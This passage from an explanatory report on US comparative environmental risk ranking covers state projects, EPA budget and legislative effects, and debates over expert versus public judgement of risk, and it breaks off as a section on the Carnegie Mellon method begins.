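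However, the groups didn't reach their conclusions independently. Many projects modeled their problem lists on EPA's 1987 list. Vermont's work groups did original research mainly on local problems and relied heavily on data from earlier projects for national ones, including indoor air pollution. If the original radon estimates had been too high, several projects could have repeated the error.

Konisky's scores imply that hazardous waste was rated high in 3, medium in 24 and low in only 5 of the 32 rankings that included it, contrary to the common claim that these rankings found it to be a low risk. Some of those mediums come from his conversion, since he counted "medium/low" as medium. Participants generally thought hazardous waste was less serious than indoor air, but that doesn't mean they thought it hardly mattered.

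Fewer than half the rankings included lead, but more than half of those that did rated it high. The organizers of the others may have left it out because they had counted it under air or drinking water, or because another agency dealt with it. Konisky warned that a problem left out of a ranking was not necessarily small.

Two years before Konisky's first paper, Jones looked at the projects' rankings and found no "dramatic trends". He thought it was probably inappropriate to draw conclusions from them as a group. His view and Konisky's can both be right, because the health rankings agree on a few broad categories, but a state can't use that agreement to decide which indoor pollutant to tackle first. Konisky also didn't compare the rankings of ecological damage or quality of life, where local conditions and values could matter more.

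### What changed afterward

Supporters credited the projects with laws, new programs, extra money and better cooperation. The best-documented changes vary a lot in how closely they follow from a ranking:

| Place | Reported change | Connection with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Clean air law in 1991 | Air pollution ranked high, but federal law had also changed |
| Vermont | New indoor air program | Indoor air ranked first for health |
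| Hawaii | First state indoor air program; testing of children for lead | Indoor air ranked high, and the project identified people at risk from lead |
| Ohio | $500,000 for environmental education | The money was for using the project's results, not for reducing one high-ranking risk |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Almost $1 million for work on the Elizabeth River | The river was the project's only subject from the start |

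Hawaii and Vermont are the best examples of a ranking that led officials to act on a neglected risk. Morgenstern had expected the first steps on such risks to be good value, and a small indoor air program is the kind of step he meant. But neither Gutenson nor Jones reported whether the programs reduced anyone's exposure.

None of these changes involved taking money from a lower-risk problem. Jones wrote that agency resources had shifted after several rankings, but his examples were new activities, such as Ohio's education spending and the work on the Elizabeth River. He didn't identify any program that lost money to pay for them.

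Most of the accounts also come from people with a stake in the projects. Gutenson worked in the EPA division that sponsored them. Minard had directed Vermont's project and then a center at Vermont Law School that studied and promoted comparative risk. Jones ran an institute in the same field and had worked with Minard on a 1993 study of the state projects. Gutenson cited that study for her examples from Washington and Vermont, so her account of those two states does not independently confirm Minard's.

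This makes their criticisms more convincing than their praise. Gutenson admitted that large, sudden changes in spending were not typical, and that EPA staff still pointed to the results of the earliest projects. The director of California's project had similarly told a meeting that many people cited Washington's air law, but that he had not seen a report of similar results from any recent project.

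Gutenson thought this was partly because the successes were hard to trace. A project in Ohio or Louisiana took a local name, and a different group often carried out its proposals years later. The list of documented changes is therefore probably incomplete, but that doesn't justify counting successes nobody has found.

David Feldman, Ruth Anne Hanahan and Ralph Perhac examined the evidence more systematically in *Environmental Priority-Setting Through Comparative Risk Assessment* (1999), using project reports, independent studies and a survey of participants. They found that many projects had successfully ranked their risks, but few had then developed strategies for managing them. None of the projects they evaluated had documented a working system for setting environmental priorities and acting on them. Many had also made little or no provision for evaluating their results.

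Both Feldman's team and the insiders thought the projects had improved cooperation. Participants said they had learned about other programs and agreed with old opponents more than they had expected. In Louisiana, according to Gutenson, the project brought several agencies, companies, citizens and advocacy groups together for the first time to work on common goals. These reports are believable because they come from many places, but they are mostly testimony, and people who have spent months or years on a project have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Minard acknowledged that nobody had tried to quantify the projects' effect on how well agencies were managed.

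The evidence on public education is weaker. Jones described Vermont as a well-documented change of opinion because the committee's ranking differed from the earlier survey. But different people answered the survey and ranked the risks, and they might have disagreed from the start, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind. Interviews with participants in other states suggested to Jones that opinions did often change, though only among people who had been closely involved. He thought that people who only saw the published ranking might not change their views.

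If so, the projects could do little to win the broad support EPA wanted for new priorities. Even Vermont's active public committee had only 20 members.

### Why the projects faded

The decline happened mainly because few new projects started. Gutenson counted ten completed state and territorial projects in 1997, and Konisky reported 24 for 2001, so many of those under way in 1997 did finish. But Gutenson listed 16 states with projects in progress, while Konisky named only New Jersey and New York.

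None of the evaluators studied the decline directly, but their accounts suggest several causes. The most important was probably that a ranking gave state officials little power to change anything. Federal law required many of their programs, and legislators wrote the budgets. Each program also had its own history and design, and nothing encouraged managers to move resources between them. Jones concluded that the projects typically couldn't gather enough political power to overcome these obstacles.

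Most projects left the cost and effect of each remedy to the second phase, which was the hardest. According to Jones, the analysis in that phase was less rigorous than the risk ranking, and the participants usually gave up trying to set priorities. In Vermont, the governor changed at this point.

Jones thought two local projects had come closer to setting priorities because environmental agencies didn't run them. In the Cleveland area, a university coordinated the project, and the participants looked for problems where no agency was taking the lead. The Elizabeth River group had a single goal and a short list of possible actions. Neither project had to take money from an established program, which may explain why they got further but also makes them poor models for a state agency with dozens of legal duties.

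EPA's support was changing too. The agency had started the program as a five-year plan. By April 1997, Gutenson's division had only four new comparative risk projects in planning, but it was giving small grants for ten projects to develop environmental indicators, measurements of whether conditions are improving. Vermont, Washington and Colorado were on the list. Some communities also made their rankings part of broader plans. Charlottesville, Virginia, included its project in a sustainability plan and began setting targets for 159 indicators. Officials in these places may have kept using the information after they stopped calling it comparative risk.

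The New Jersey Comparative Risk Project, one of the later projects, produced 178 analyses of 88 sources of environmental harm, several times the usual two dozen. Its participants urged the state's environmental managers to use the results to set priorities. They also noted that some threats, including changes in land use and the indoor environment, would need action from several agencies.

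## Did the federal rankings change EPA's budget or the law?

After 1987, EPA routinely compared risks, but mostly within individual programs. Officials moved little money between programs, and Congress never passed a law allowing them to move much. Policy on some of the problems EPA had neglected in 1987 changed a great deal, but mainly because of treaties, lawsuits, new science and elections.

### Writing risk into the budget

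The earliest effect was on how EPA justified its spending. In preparing the fiscal year 1991 budget, officials analyzed how much risk reduction each proposed change would gain or lose. According to GAO, EPA reported this in March 1990, six months before the Science Advisory Board published its review. The review therefore can't have prompted the analysis, but the 1987 ranking may have, along with GAO's 1988 advice to consider risk in planning and budgeting.

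The analysis covered only changes to the budget. If the managers of a $100 million program asked for another $3 million, they had to show what the $3 million would achieve, but they didn't have to justify the $100 million. Morgenstern had complained that the old budget process didn't review existing spending, and the new method didn't fix that.

EPA also had little freedom to move money during the year. It could shift up to $1 million between activities within the same appropriation without formal approval from Congress. It needed the consent of both Congress and the White House budget office to move money between appropriations. Superfund had its own appropriation, so EPA couldn't transfer even a small sum from waste sites to radon on its own.

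From about 1990, each program also had to write a four-year plan with measurable goals for reducing environmental risk. This was difficult because EPA mostly measured its own activity. In fiscal year 1988, 141 of the 146 measures in its management system counted things that the agency or polluters did, such as inspections. By these measures, EPA's work on Puget Sound was a success, because staff had issued every water pollution permit. When the agency looked at the Sound itself, it found contaminated sediment, fish with tumors, and a growing number of closed shellfish beds.

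About 3 percent of EPA's performance measures tracked outcomes in 1988. By 2000, 19 percent of its 364 measures did. GAO's Peter Guerrero gave the 2000 figure at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, published as *Comparative Risk Assessment* (2002). He credited a 1993 law that required every federal agency to report on its results. The rankings may have made EPA more willing to measure outcomes, but the agency made little progress until Congress required it to report results.

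### The money a decade later

Superfund is the obvious test of whether the rankings changed EPA's spending, because GAO had cited waste sites as its example of a lower risk with a large budget. The figures for 1987 and for climate are approximate.

| | 1987 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's total budget | $5.4 billion | $7 billion |
| Superfund | $1.4 billion (26%) | $1.5 billion (21%) |
| Grants to states for radon | No grant program yet | At most $10 million a year under the 1988 radon law (0.1%) |
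| Climate change | Several million, including indoor air (about 0.1%) | Roughly $100 million (1.4%) |

The later totals for EPA and Superfund come from GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (1999). The 1987 Superfund figure is higher than GAO's annualized cost because it is the amount Congress appropriated.

Superfund's share of the budget fell by about five percentage points, and its funding, adjusted for inflation, was about a quarter lower in 1999 than in 1987. This decline was consistent with the rankings, but Congress had other reasons to limit its funding. Many members were unhappy with slow cleanups and expensive lawsuits, and GAO had listed Superfund as at high risk of fraud and waste since 1990.

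Radon didn't benefit much. Even if Congress had provided the full $10 million for state grants, Superfund would have received 150 times as much. Spending on climate grew far more, mostly through voluntary energy-saving programs that the Clinton administration promoted after the United States joined the 1992 climate treaty. At the end of the decade, most of the problems ranked highest were still among those EPA spent the least on.

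GAO saw the same lack of change. In *Management Issues Facing the Environmental Protection Agency* (1993), GAO was still telling EPA to set priorities among its programs by risk. In 1999, GAO reported that EPA had begun using risk to allocate part of its cleanup money, but this meant choosing among waste sites rather than among programs.

### Comparing risks inside one program

EPA's policy office told the Senate committee in 2000 that the rankings had become part of how the agency worked. Al McGartland, who directed EPA's center for environmental economics, said he would struggle to find a program manager who didn't know the results of the rankings. EPA said in written testimony that its research office used relative risk when ranking research priorities each year, and that budget guidance required managers to describe how much risk their proposals would reduce.

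The best examples came from the air program. The Clean Air Act required EPA to schedule emission standards for 174 categories of sources. Staff used emission estimates, data on health effects and some population figures to estimate roughly which categories posed the most risk, then considered the workload and how long each standard would take. The law also required EPA to identify at least 30 pollutants that posed the greatest threat in the largest number of urban areas. Staff combined three separate rankings into a list of 33.

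In 1996 Congress wrote a similar principle into the drinking water law, telling EPA to concentrate on the contaminants that posed the greatest risk. In 1986 it had given the agency a long list of contaminants to regulate. The general enthusiasm for risk comparisons probably contributed to the change, as did complaints from small towns about the cost of the old requirements and a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made about 400,000 people ill.

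Senator Bob Smith, who chaired the 2000 hearing, complained that EPA compared risks within each "stovepipe", such as air or waste, but hardly ever between them. A town could have an ugly but fairly harmless Superfund site, dirty air and a polluted river, and still have to spend its money on the Superfund site. McGartland agreed that comparisons across programs were difficult, and admitted that he didn't know how to weigh the risk to people near a Superfund site against the risk from particles in the air.

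Guerrero thought the main obstacle was missing data. EPA's database of chemical hazards, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), lacked basic toxicity data for about two thirds of the known hazardous air pollutants. Government surveys were measuring human exposure to only 6 percent of the 1,456 toxic chemicals that GAO had reviewed.

These gaps were serious, but they can't explain why EPA compared risks within programs but not between them. The air office had the same poor data on hazardous pollutants and still produced its rankings, because the law required them. No law required anyone to compare an air pollutant with a waste site, and none let EPA act on such a comparison. In written testimony, EPA also gave reasons to depart from a ranking even with perfect data, such as legal deadlines, fairness and the wishes of a community that considers its own problem urgent.

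### Congress tries to require comparisons

The most direct solution was to replace EPA's separate statutes with a single law. The Conservation Foundation had drafted one, which GAO described in 1991. It would have required EPA to prevent "unreasonable risk" from every pollutant in every part of the environment. EPA would have considered cost, available substitutes and feasibility as well as risk, and could have planned its budget for the whole agency at once. Bills to make EPA a Cabinet department would have set up a commission to study such reforms, but the bills didn't pass.

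Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, tried a more modest approach. In 1992 he made risk assessment the subject of his first hearing as chairman of the Senate environment committee. His bills in the early 1990s would have had EPA appoint experts to rank environmental risks and report to Congress, but none became law.

Other members of Congress tried to require risk comparisons for individual regulations. In 1993 the Senate passed a bill to make EPA a Cabinet department, with an amendment from Senator Bennett Johnston that required the agency to compare the risk addressed by each new health or environmental rule with other risks people face. In 1994 House leaders proposed terms of debate that would have prevented a vote on a similar amendment. House members rejected those terms, and the bill died.

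Republicans won control of Congress later that year, and in 1995 the House passed a much broader bill on risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. The Senate version would have required regulators to set risk-based priorities, among many other requirements. Democrats blocked it with a filibuster, and its supporters fell two votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. President Clinton opposed it, so it might not have become law anyway.

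*The Role of Risk Analysis and Risk Management in Environmental Protection* (Schierow 2002), an issue brief for Congress, summarizes the debate over these bills and their successors. Supporters thought more analysis would direct money to the worst risks and avoid needlessly expensive rules. Opponents thought that analysts could manipulate the results, that small groups facing high risks would lose out, and that the work would delay protection.

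The concern about delay was reasonable. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 deaths a year, and a new analysis requirement delays it by six months. About 50 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The analysis could still be worthwhile if it improved the rule enough to prevent 110 deaths a year, because the extra 10 a year would offset the delay after five years. If the analysis didn't improve the rule, nothing would offset those 50 deaths.

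A requirement for good science could also cause trouble in court. A later Senate bill, S. 746, would have required agencies to consider all relevant and reliable data and to follow the weight of the evidence. Schierow pointed out that scientists could read this as an instruction to decide using whatever data existed or to collect more first, and either reading could lead to a lawsuit.

By this time, the bills had little to do with Thomas's question of which problems deserved more of EPA's attention. A test for each new rule can't answer that question, because it examines only problems the agency already plans to regulate. It could even make neglect worse, since EPA would have to do extra work to take up a new problem but not to continue its old programs. Combining such tests with risk ranking probably alienated some people who might have accepted ranking as a planning tool.

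Congress did pass some requirements for analysis. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 required agencies to choose the cheapest, most cost-effective or least burdensome way to achieve a rule's goal, or to explain why they hadn't. That requirement could improve a regulation once EPA had decided to write it. Schierow found that Congress had lost much of its interest in new risk legislation by 2001 and 2002, perhaps because the Bush administration was promoting risk analysis through White House directives.

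Congress could also influence EPA's priorities through the budget. At its request, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonpartisan organization that advises the government on management, studied EPA and published *Setting Priorities, Getting Results* in 1995. The report urged EPA to use risk comparisons in setting priorities and to connect its plans to its budget. It also recommended giving capable states more freedom and called on Congress to integrate EPA's statutes.

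The Senate subcommittee that funded EPA used these recommendations to demand that the agency identify its highest priorities and what they would cost. It complained that EPA was refusing to say which activities addressed the greatest risks. EPA replied that it was already working on priorities and had to consider legal mandates and deadlines as well as risk. Congress had written most of those mandates, but it never passed the integrated statute the academy had recommended.

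States got some of the freedom the report called for. In 1995 they and EPA agreed on a partnership system under which a state could combine several federal grants and negotiate its priorities with the agency. For example, a state could combine its grants for drinking water and solid waste, then spend more on drinking water if a risk comparison showed that one of its sources was especially dangerous. By 1999, 33 states had signed performance agreements with EPA, but they still had to meet every federal requirement, including those that addressed low risks.

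### The board tries again

In the mid-1990s, EPA asked the Science Advisory Board to update its 1990 report. The board called the work the Integrated Risk Project and set up four subcommittees under a steering committee. According to a conference abstract, *The role of risk in environmental decision making*, the project would produce "an integrated list of risks" to health and the environment, along with cost-effective options for reducing them. That would have gone well beyond the earlier rankings, because the 1987 staff had left out remedies and the 1990 committee had kept health and ecology apart.

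The health subcommittee considered four ways to rank risks:

1. Start with a pollutant or other stress and estimate the illness it causes.
2. Start with illnesses and deaths and work backward to their environmental causes.
3. Start with sources of pollution, such as a type of factory, and estimate the cases that each one causes.
4. Start with a pollutant, but account for how exposure varies across the population.

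The second approach could be a check on the others. Suppose 1,000 people a year develop a disease, and separate estimates for five pollutants add up to 1,400 cases. Some of the estimates may be too high, or some cases may need two causes, as with radon and smoking. A ranking based only on separate estimates for each pollutant wouldn't reveal the problem. Working backward from disease to cause is also difficult, because researchers can rarely tell from a tumor what caused it.

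The board published its final report, *Toward Integrated Environmental Decision-Making*, in August 2000. It contained a decision-making framework instead of the promised list. Officials would first define a problem broadly, then analyze the risks and options together and choose an option, and finally carry out the decision and measure the results. The framework was sensible, and it brought costs and public values into the process much earlier than the 1987 study had. But an EPA budget officer couldn't learn from it whether radon deserved more money than waste sites.

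The board had experienced scientists, several years and two earlier rankings to build on, but it still backed away from producing a single list of health and ecological risks. Such a list would have required the value judgment that both earlier groups had avoided.

### What happened to the neglected risks

Ozone depletion, radon, other indoor air pollution and global warming were four of the best-known problems on which EPA made little effort in 1987. Their later histories differ so much that the ranking can't have been the main cause of all four.

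Ozone depletion had the best outcome. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Environmentalists had already sued EPA for failing to regulate the chemicals responsible, and the settlement gave the agency a timetable for a decision. Formal treaty talks began in December 1986, two months before the date on EPA's staff reports. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and Congress wrote a phaseout of the chemicals into the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments.

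The ranking came too late to start any of this. Thomas had commissioned it and also pushed for the treaty, so the growing scientific evidence probably led to both. According to a 2022 international scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

The ranking is more likely to have influenced radon policy. Congress passed its main radon law in October 1988, 20 months after the date of the staff's reports. But radon was already in the news. In 1984 an engineer named Stanley Watras had set off the radiation alarms at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant because of the radon in his house, and EPA published advice for homeowners in 1986. The ranking may have strengthened the case for a program that was already developing.

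That program relied on advice, training and small grants, and no federal law made most homeowners test for radon or remove it. Schierow cited an estimate of 13,600 lung cancer deaths a year from radon in 2002, well within the range that EPA's staff had used in 1987. In 2003 EPA raised its own estimate to about 21,000. Because the methods differed, these estimates don't prove that radon became more dangerous, but they give no sign that the problem had gone away. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have ended the radon grants to states.

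Secondhand smoke accounted for most of the 1987 cancer estimate for other indoor air pollution. Early in 1993, EPA published an assessment that classified this smoke as a human carcinogen and attributed to it about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among nonsmokers. States and cities took most of the action that followed, banning smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. EPA's assessment gave them useful evidence, but the Surgeon General had already reported in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. In the early 1990s, the Senate passed bills to create a broader federal indoor air program, but the House never did, so EPA still has no general power to regulate the air inside homes. The ranking may have helped the agency's small advisory program, as it did in Hawaii and Vermont.

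Global warming is the clearest case of courts and elections changing EPA's priorities. In 2007, after Massachusetts and others sued, the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. In 2009, under President Obama, EPA found that these gases endanger public health and welfare, and it used this finding to regulate emissions from cars and power plants. The Supreme Court put Obama's main power plant rule on hold in 2016, and the first Trump administration repealed it.

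The funding changed even faster. In 2022 a Democratic Congress gave EPA $27 billion, about three times its usual annual budget, for a fund to finance clean energy and other projects that cut emissions. A Republican Congress repealed the fund in 2025, and the same year EPA set out to withdraw the 2009 finding. Global warming's high ecological rank in 1987 and 1990 didn't protect the fund when control of the government changed.

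### EPA's priorities today

EPA doesn't appear to use an agency-wide risk ranking to set its budget today. It told the Senate in 2000 that it would probably never use one mechanically, and it has not published a successor to the board's 1990 lists. In 2025 its Administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced five priorities: clean air, land and water; energy production; faster permits; artificial intelligence; and car industry jobs. Only the first is a group of environmental problems, and it covers most of what EPA does.

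EPA still uses rankings within individual programs. It scores waste sites to decide which belong on the national cleanup list, and a 2016 law requires it to sort existing chemicals into high and low priorities before it evaluates them.

A new agency-wide comparison would also need scientists and data, and both are under threat. The Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* reports that the White House proposed cutting EPA's budget by $4.6 billion, or 52 percent, from the amount enacted for fiscal year 2026. The plan would eliminate the Office of Research and Development, which in 2000 was using relative risk to rank EPA's research. The group campaigns against such cuts and was also defending IRIS, the database whose gaps Guerrero had described to the Senate in 2000. The proposal isn't final, since Congress decides how much EPA gets.

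## Whose judgement should a risk ranking express?

In 1987 EPA's staff agreed to ignore whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. Lee Thomas, who had commissioned their ranking, told EPA Journal later that year that the public gave these qualities great weight and that EPA should keep them in mind, but he didn't say how.

If these qualities belong in a ranking, experts can't produce it alone. Otherwise, the public's list of worries is mostly mistakes. The evidence supports a position between these two, because people misjudge how often many hazards kill but also care about things that a count of deaths leaves out. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later designed a ranking method to correct these misjudgements while keeping people's values, and it has done fairly well in experiments.

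### Public concern as a mistake

Before the Senate confirmed William Reilly as head of EPA, Senator Moynihan warned him not to let the agency "become transported by middle-class enthusiasms". Reilly took this to mean that he should pay attention to science. He later wrote in EPA Journal that the country needed to "make rational risk assessment a part of every citizen's common sense". On this view, the public's list differs from the experts' list because the public hasn't been taught enough about risk.

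Much of the evidence for this view comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, although he didn't share it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed Slovic's work in *The Laws of Fear* (2001). In one study, participants learned that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism, homicide and cancer, and too low for stroke, asthma, emphysema and diabetes. People also tended to think, wrongly, that accidents killed more Americans than disease did, and that homicide killed more than suicide.

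Slovic attributed much of this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and then sales fall steadily as memories fade. People's values are unlikely to change that fast, so memory probably explains most of the rise and fall.

People also have mistaken ideas about chemicals. Slovic asked toxicologists and members of the public whether they agreed with statements such as "If you are exposed to a carcinogen, then you are likely to get cancer." At the doses EPA usually regulates, this is badly wrong. But his list also included the statement that a cancer-causing agent has no safe level of exposure, and EPA's own cancer assessors assumed this in 1987, so someone who disagrees with a toxicologist isn't always ignorant of the science.

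Sunstein concluded that sensible policymakers should generally follow the science and not the public. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, had already proposed doing this through a small group of expert risk managers in the White House with authority across agencies. Senator Joseph Biden criticized the idea in 1994, when the Senate was considering Breyer for the Supreme Court. Biden said Americans already knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did, but still feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume they would change their values after seeing a cost-benefit analysis.

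Biden was making a claim about facts as well as values, and Slovic's other studies give it some support.

### What people mean by risk

In the late 1970s, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organization), 30 college students and 25 members of a business and service club. The researchers also asked 15 professionals in risk assessment. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

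| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the best estimates of how many people each item killed in a year, but the lay groups' ratings followed them only loosely.

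Ignorance of the death counts doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers asked for estimates of annual deaths, the League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they still rated it the riskiest. They were thinking about a disastrous year, which many of them believed could bring more than 10,000 deaths.

To find out what else people were reacting to, the researchers had participants rate each hazard on characteristics such as how new it was, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether it could kill many people at once. In a larger version with 81 hazards, the characteristics fell into two main clusters. One, which Slovic called "dread", covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, often fatal and unfairly distributed. The other, "unknown risk", covered hazards that were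 new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings were not closely related to either cluster.

Slovic argued from results like these that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Sunstein thought some of Slovic's own findings undermined this claim. The results also call for caution because the early samples were small and local. And a correlation between dread and perceived risk can't show that dread makes people rate a hazard as risky, since someone who already thinks a hazard is deadly will probably say they dread it.

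The fear of a nuclear disaster also depends on both how likely people think such an accident is and how much worse they think it is for 10,000 people to die together than separately. An engineer may be able to correct their estimate of the likelihood but has no special authority over the second judgement, which is about value.

Slovic, Dan Kahan and two colleagues took the argument further in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein's work on risk. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews, and that this also helps explain why experts disagree with one another. If they are right, education will close less of the gap than Reilly hoped. It would also be hard for EPA to simply follow the public, because people with different worldviews fear different things.

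### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, a professor of environmental journalism at Rutgers University, turned this research into advice for officials. In EPA Journal he proposed defining risk as the sum of "hazard", the expected death rate, and "outrage", everything else that people react to. He thought the public gave too little attention to hazard and the experts ignored outrage, so the two groups ranked risks differently.

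Sandman's outrage factors included whether people had chosen the risk, whether they could control it, whether it fell on them unfairly, and whether the agency in charge was honest with them. He also described two hazards, A and B. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 people sometime in the next decade. B's expected toll is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths over ten years, or 50 a year, the same as A's. Sandman expected society to tolerate A and refuse B.

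One argument for taking outrage seriously is that fear is itself a harm. A family that loses sleep over a waste site is worse off even if nobody gets cancer. Arnold & Porter's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996) cites the sociologist Kai Erikson on the special dread people feel toward poisons, and argues that a government that ignores public sentiment ignores part of people's welfare.

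Some of Sandman's factors do distort people's judgement of risk, although he insisted that they were "not distortions" but part of what people mean by risk. One is memorability, the way an accident such as Bhopal makes a risk easy to imagine. Slovic and Sunstein called this the availability heuristic and blamed it for errors. The memory of one chemical accident is useful evidence that such accidents can happen, but a vivid memory doesn't make the next one more likely.

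The factors need to be considered separately. Consent and fairness concern how people treat each other, so they matter whatever the death count. Trust is partly a matter of evidence. If a company has hidden spills before, its neighbors have good reason to doubt its new risk estimate. Dread reflects both a view about which deaths are worst and a belief about how likely they are.

Sandman's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his definition. He told officials to make serious hazards more outrageous, as campaigns against drunk driving had done, and modest hazards less so. This advice uses hazard to decide how much outrage is appropriate, which is close to what the technocrats wanted. The advice is easier to defend when officials reduce outrage by giving people a real say, which removes an actual grievance, than when they only calm people down and leave the grievance in place.

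Milton Russell, who ran EPA's policy office until March 1987, suggested a better standard in the same issue. He thought people had the right to choose to be "poorer, sicker, and less ecologically secure" by the experts' measures. In his view, risk communication succeeds when the public makes a well-informed choice, even if that choice doesn't minimize the risk. This standard lets experts correct the public's factual mistakes without overruling its values. But Russell still assumed the experts' estimates would be a neutral starting point.

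### Hornstein's case against comparing risks

Donald Hornstein, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, disputed that assumption in *Reclaiming Environmental Law* (1992). His chapter in *Worst Things First?* developed the critique. Daniel Esty replied to him and other critics in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996). Esty had been a senior official in EPA's policy office and was defending an approach he had worked on.

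Hornstein distinguished between "hard" and "soft" versions of comparative risk. In the hard version, analysts put a price on every cost and benefit, and the government picks the option with the largest net benefit. In the soft version, the comparison is one guide among several. The hard version had supporters, including the White House budget office, which argued in the federal budget for fiscal year 1992 that agencies should set priorities by measures such as cost per life saved. Hornstein's objection to the hard version is sound, because analysts have no agreed price for much of what EPA protects. But EPA and the states mostly used the soft version, treating their rankings as a rough guide.

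He also argued that experts' risk models are not neutral, and that experts concentrate on what they consider "real" risks and play down the worst cases. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains why neutrality is hard to achieve. All the main kinds of technical risk analysis multiply the probability of an outcome by some measurable quantity, such as deaths. Choosing to measure risk this way is a value judgement, though researchers often call the result "objective risk" and treat other answers as misperceptions. If people don't behave as though they want only to minimize deaths, they may be confused, or the analyst may have been wrong about what they want.

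Esty thought better methods could fix this. For example, analysts could use expected values that properly include small chances of disaster. That would address the neglect of worst cases, but it would not help someone who thinks Sandman's hazard B is worse than A, since the two have the same expected value. So the claim about values still holds, but the claim about worst cases is weaker, because EPA's cancer assessors usually reported estimates close to an upper limit.

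Hornstein also argued that technical procedures favor groups that can always afford scientists, economists and lawyers. Esty replied that an open analysis with clear rules is harder to distort than politics without any analysis. Both points have some force. Because EPA published its data sheets, outsiders could see that it had ranked worker exposure on the basis of four substances. But a neighborhood group usually can't pay toxicologists to contest every such guess, as a trade association can, so publishing the analysis helps only if the weaker side also has an expert to read it.

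Hornstein thought the best environmental laws came from "republican moments" (unrelated to the party), when a crisis angers the public so much that Congress stops listening to the usual lobbyists. Esty pointed out that the discovery of buried chemicals under the Love Canal neighborhood in New York State was one such moment, and it produced Superfund, which many people considered badly designed and wasteful. The 1986 right-to-know law that followed Bhopal supports Hornstein's view better. It made companies report the toxic chemicals they stored and released, which gave residents information they could use to compare risks themselves. These two cases show that public anger can get a law passed, but not that it reliably produces a good one.

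*Lessons from federal pesticide regulation* (Hornstein, 1993) proposed a "cause-oriented approach" as an alternative. Regulators would spend less time estimating the harm from each pesticide and more time studying why farmers use so much pesticide, and would then change farmers' incentives. This could reduce many risks at once, including some that nobody has measured. But an official with limited money would still have to choose which causes to work on first, and would need at least a rough idea of the harm each one does.

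The critics had some influence. EPA removed risk from the list of guiding principles in its 1994 strategic plan, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. The change may have been mostly in the wording, since EPA was still using risk comparisons six years later.

### Harm that national totals hide

In 1987, the year EPA published its first ranking, the United Church of Christ published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*. The report found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities better than any other factor tested, including income. EPA's ranking counted cases nationally and did not cover patterns like this.

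The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) lists three considerations that officials often leave out when they define a risk problem: fairness, people's rights and pollution prevention. Leaving out fairness can also distort the risk estimates in at least two ways.

Assessors often estimate risk from average exposures. For years EPA assumed that people ate 6.5 grams of fish a day. In 1994 the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission reported that adults in four Northwestern tribes ate about 59 grams a day. If the fish are equally contaminated, an estimate based on EPA's average understates the risk to these adults by a factor of nine.

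The other is that a list of separate problems splits up the harm to people who face several of them. Suppose 5,000 people live near six hazards, including a waste site, a refinery and a busy road, and each hazard gives every resident a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Each hazard is expected to kill 2.5 residents, and all six together 15. If each hazard causes 500 such deaths nationally, the neighborhood accounts for only half a percent of each problem and barely affects the ranking, although its residents face a combined risk of about 3 in 1,000.

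Defenders of risk comparison can reply that analysts could report results by place, race and income. Esty argued similarly that such concerns were about the procedures in use, not about comparing risks as such. He also described an argument by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener that harm often moves to people who have no voice in the decision. If a well-organized community fights off an incinerator, the incinerator may end up in a less influential community. A government that responds to whoever complains most effectively could therefore make the distribution of harm worse. The political scientist Christopher Foreman has also argued that campaigns against waste facilities can distract poor communities from larger threats to their health.

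These replies show that comparing risks doesn't have to hide unfairness, but they don't excuse the rankings that did. A ranking based only on national totals can't show whether the same people bear several of the risks, so California's critics were right to ask for that information. Even with it, someone has to decide how much an unequal burden should matter, and the people who bear that burden have a strong claim to take part in that decision.

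### The Carnegie Mellon method

The *Deliberation* chapter of *Understanding Risk* treats analysis and discussion as complementary ways to understand a risk. A Carnegie Mellon team that included H. Keith Florig, M. Granger Morgan and Fischhoff turned that idea into a detailed procedure.

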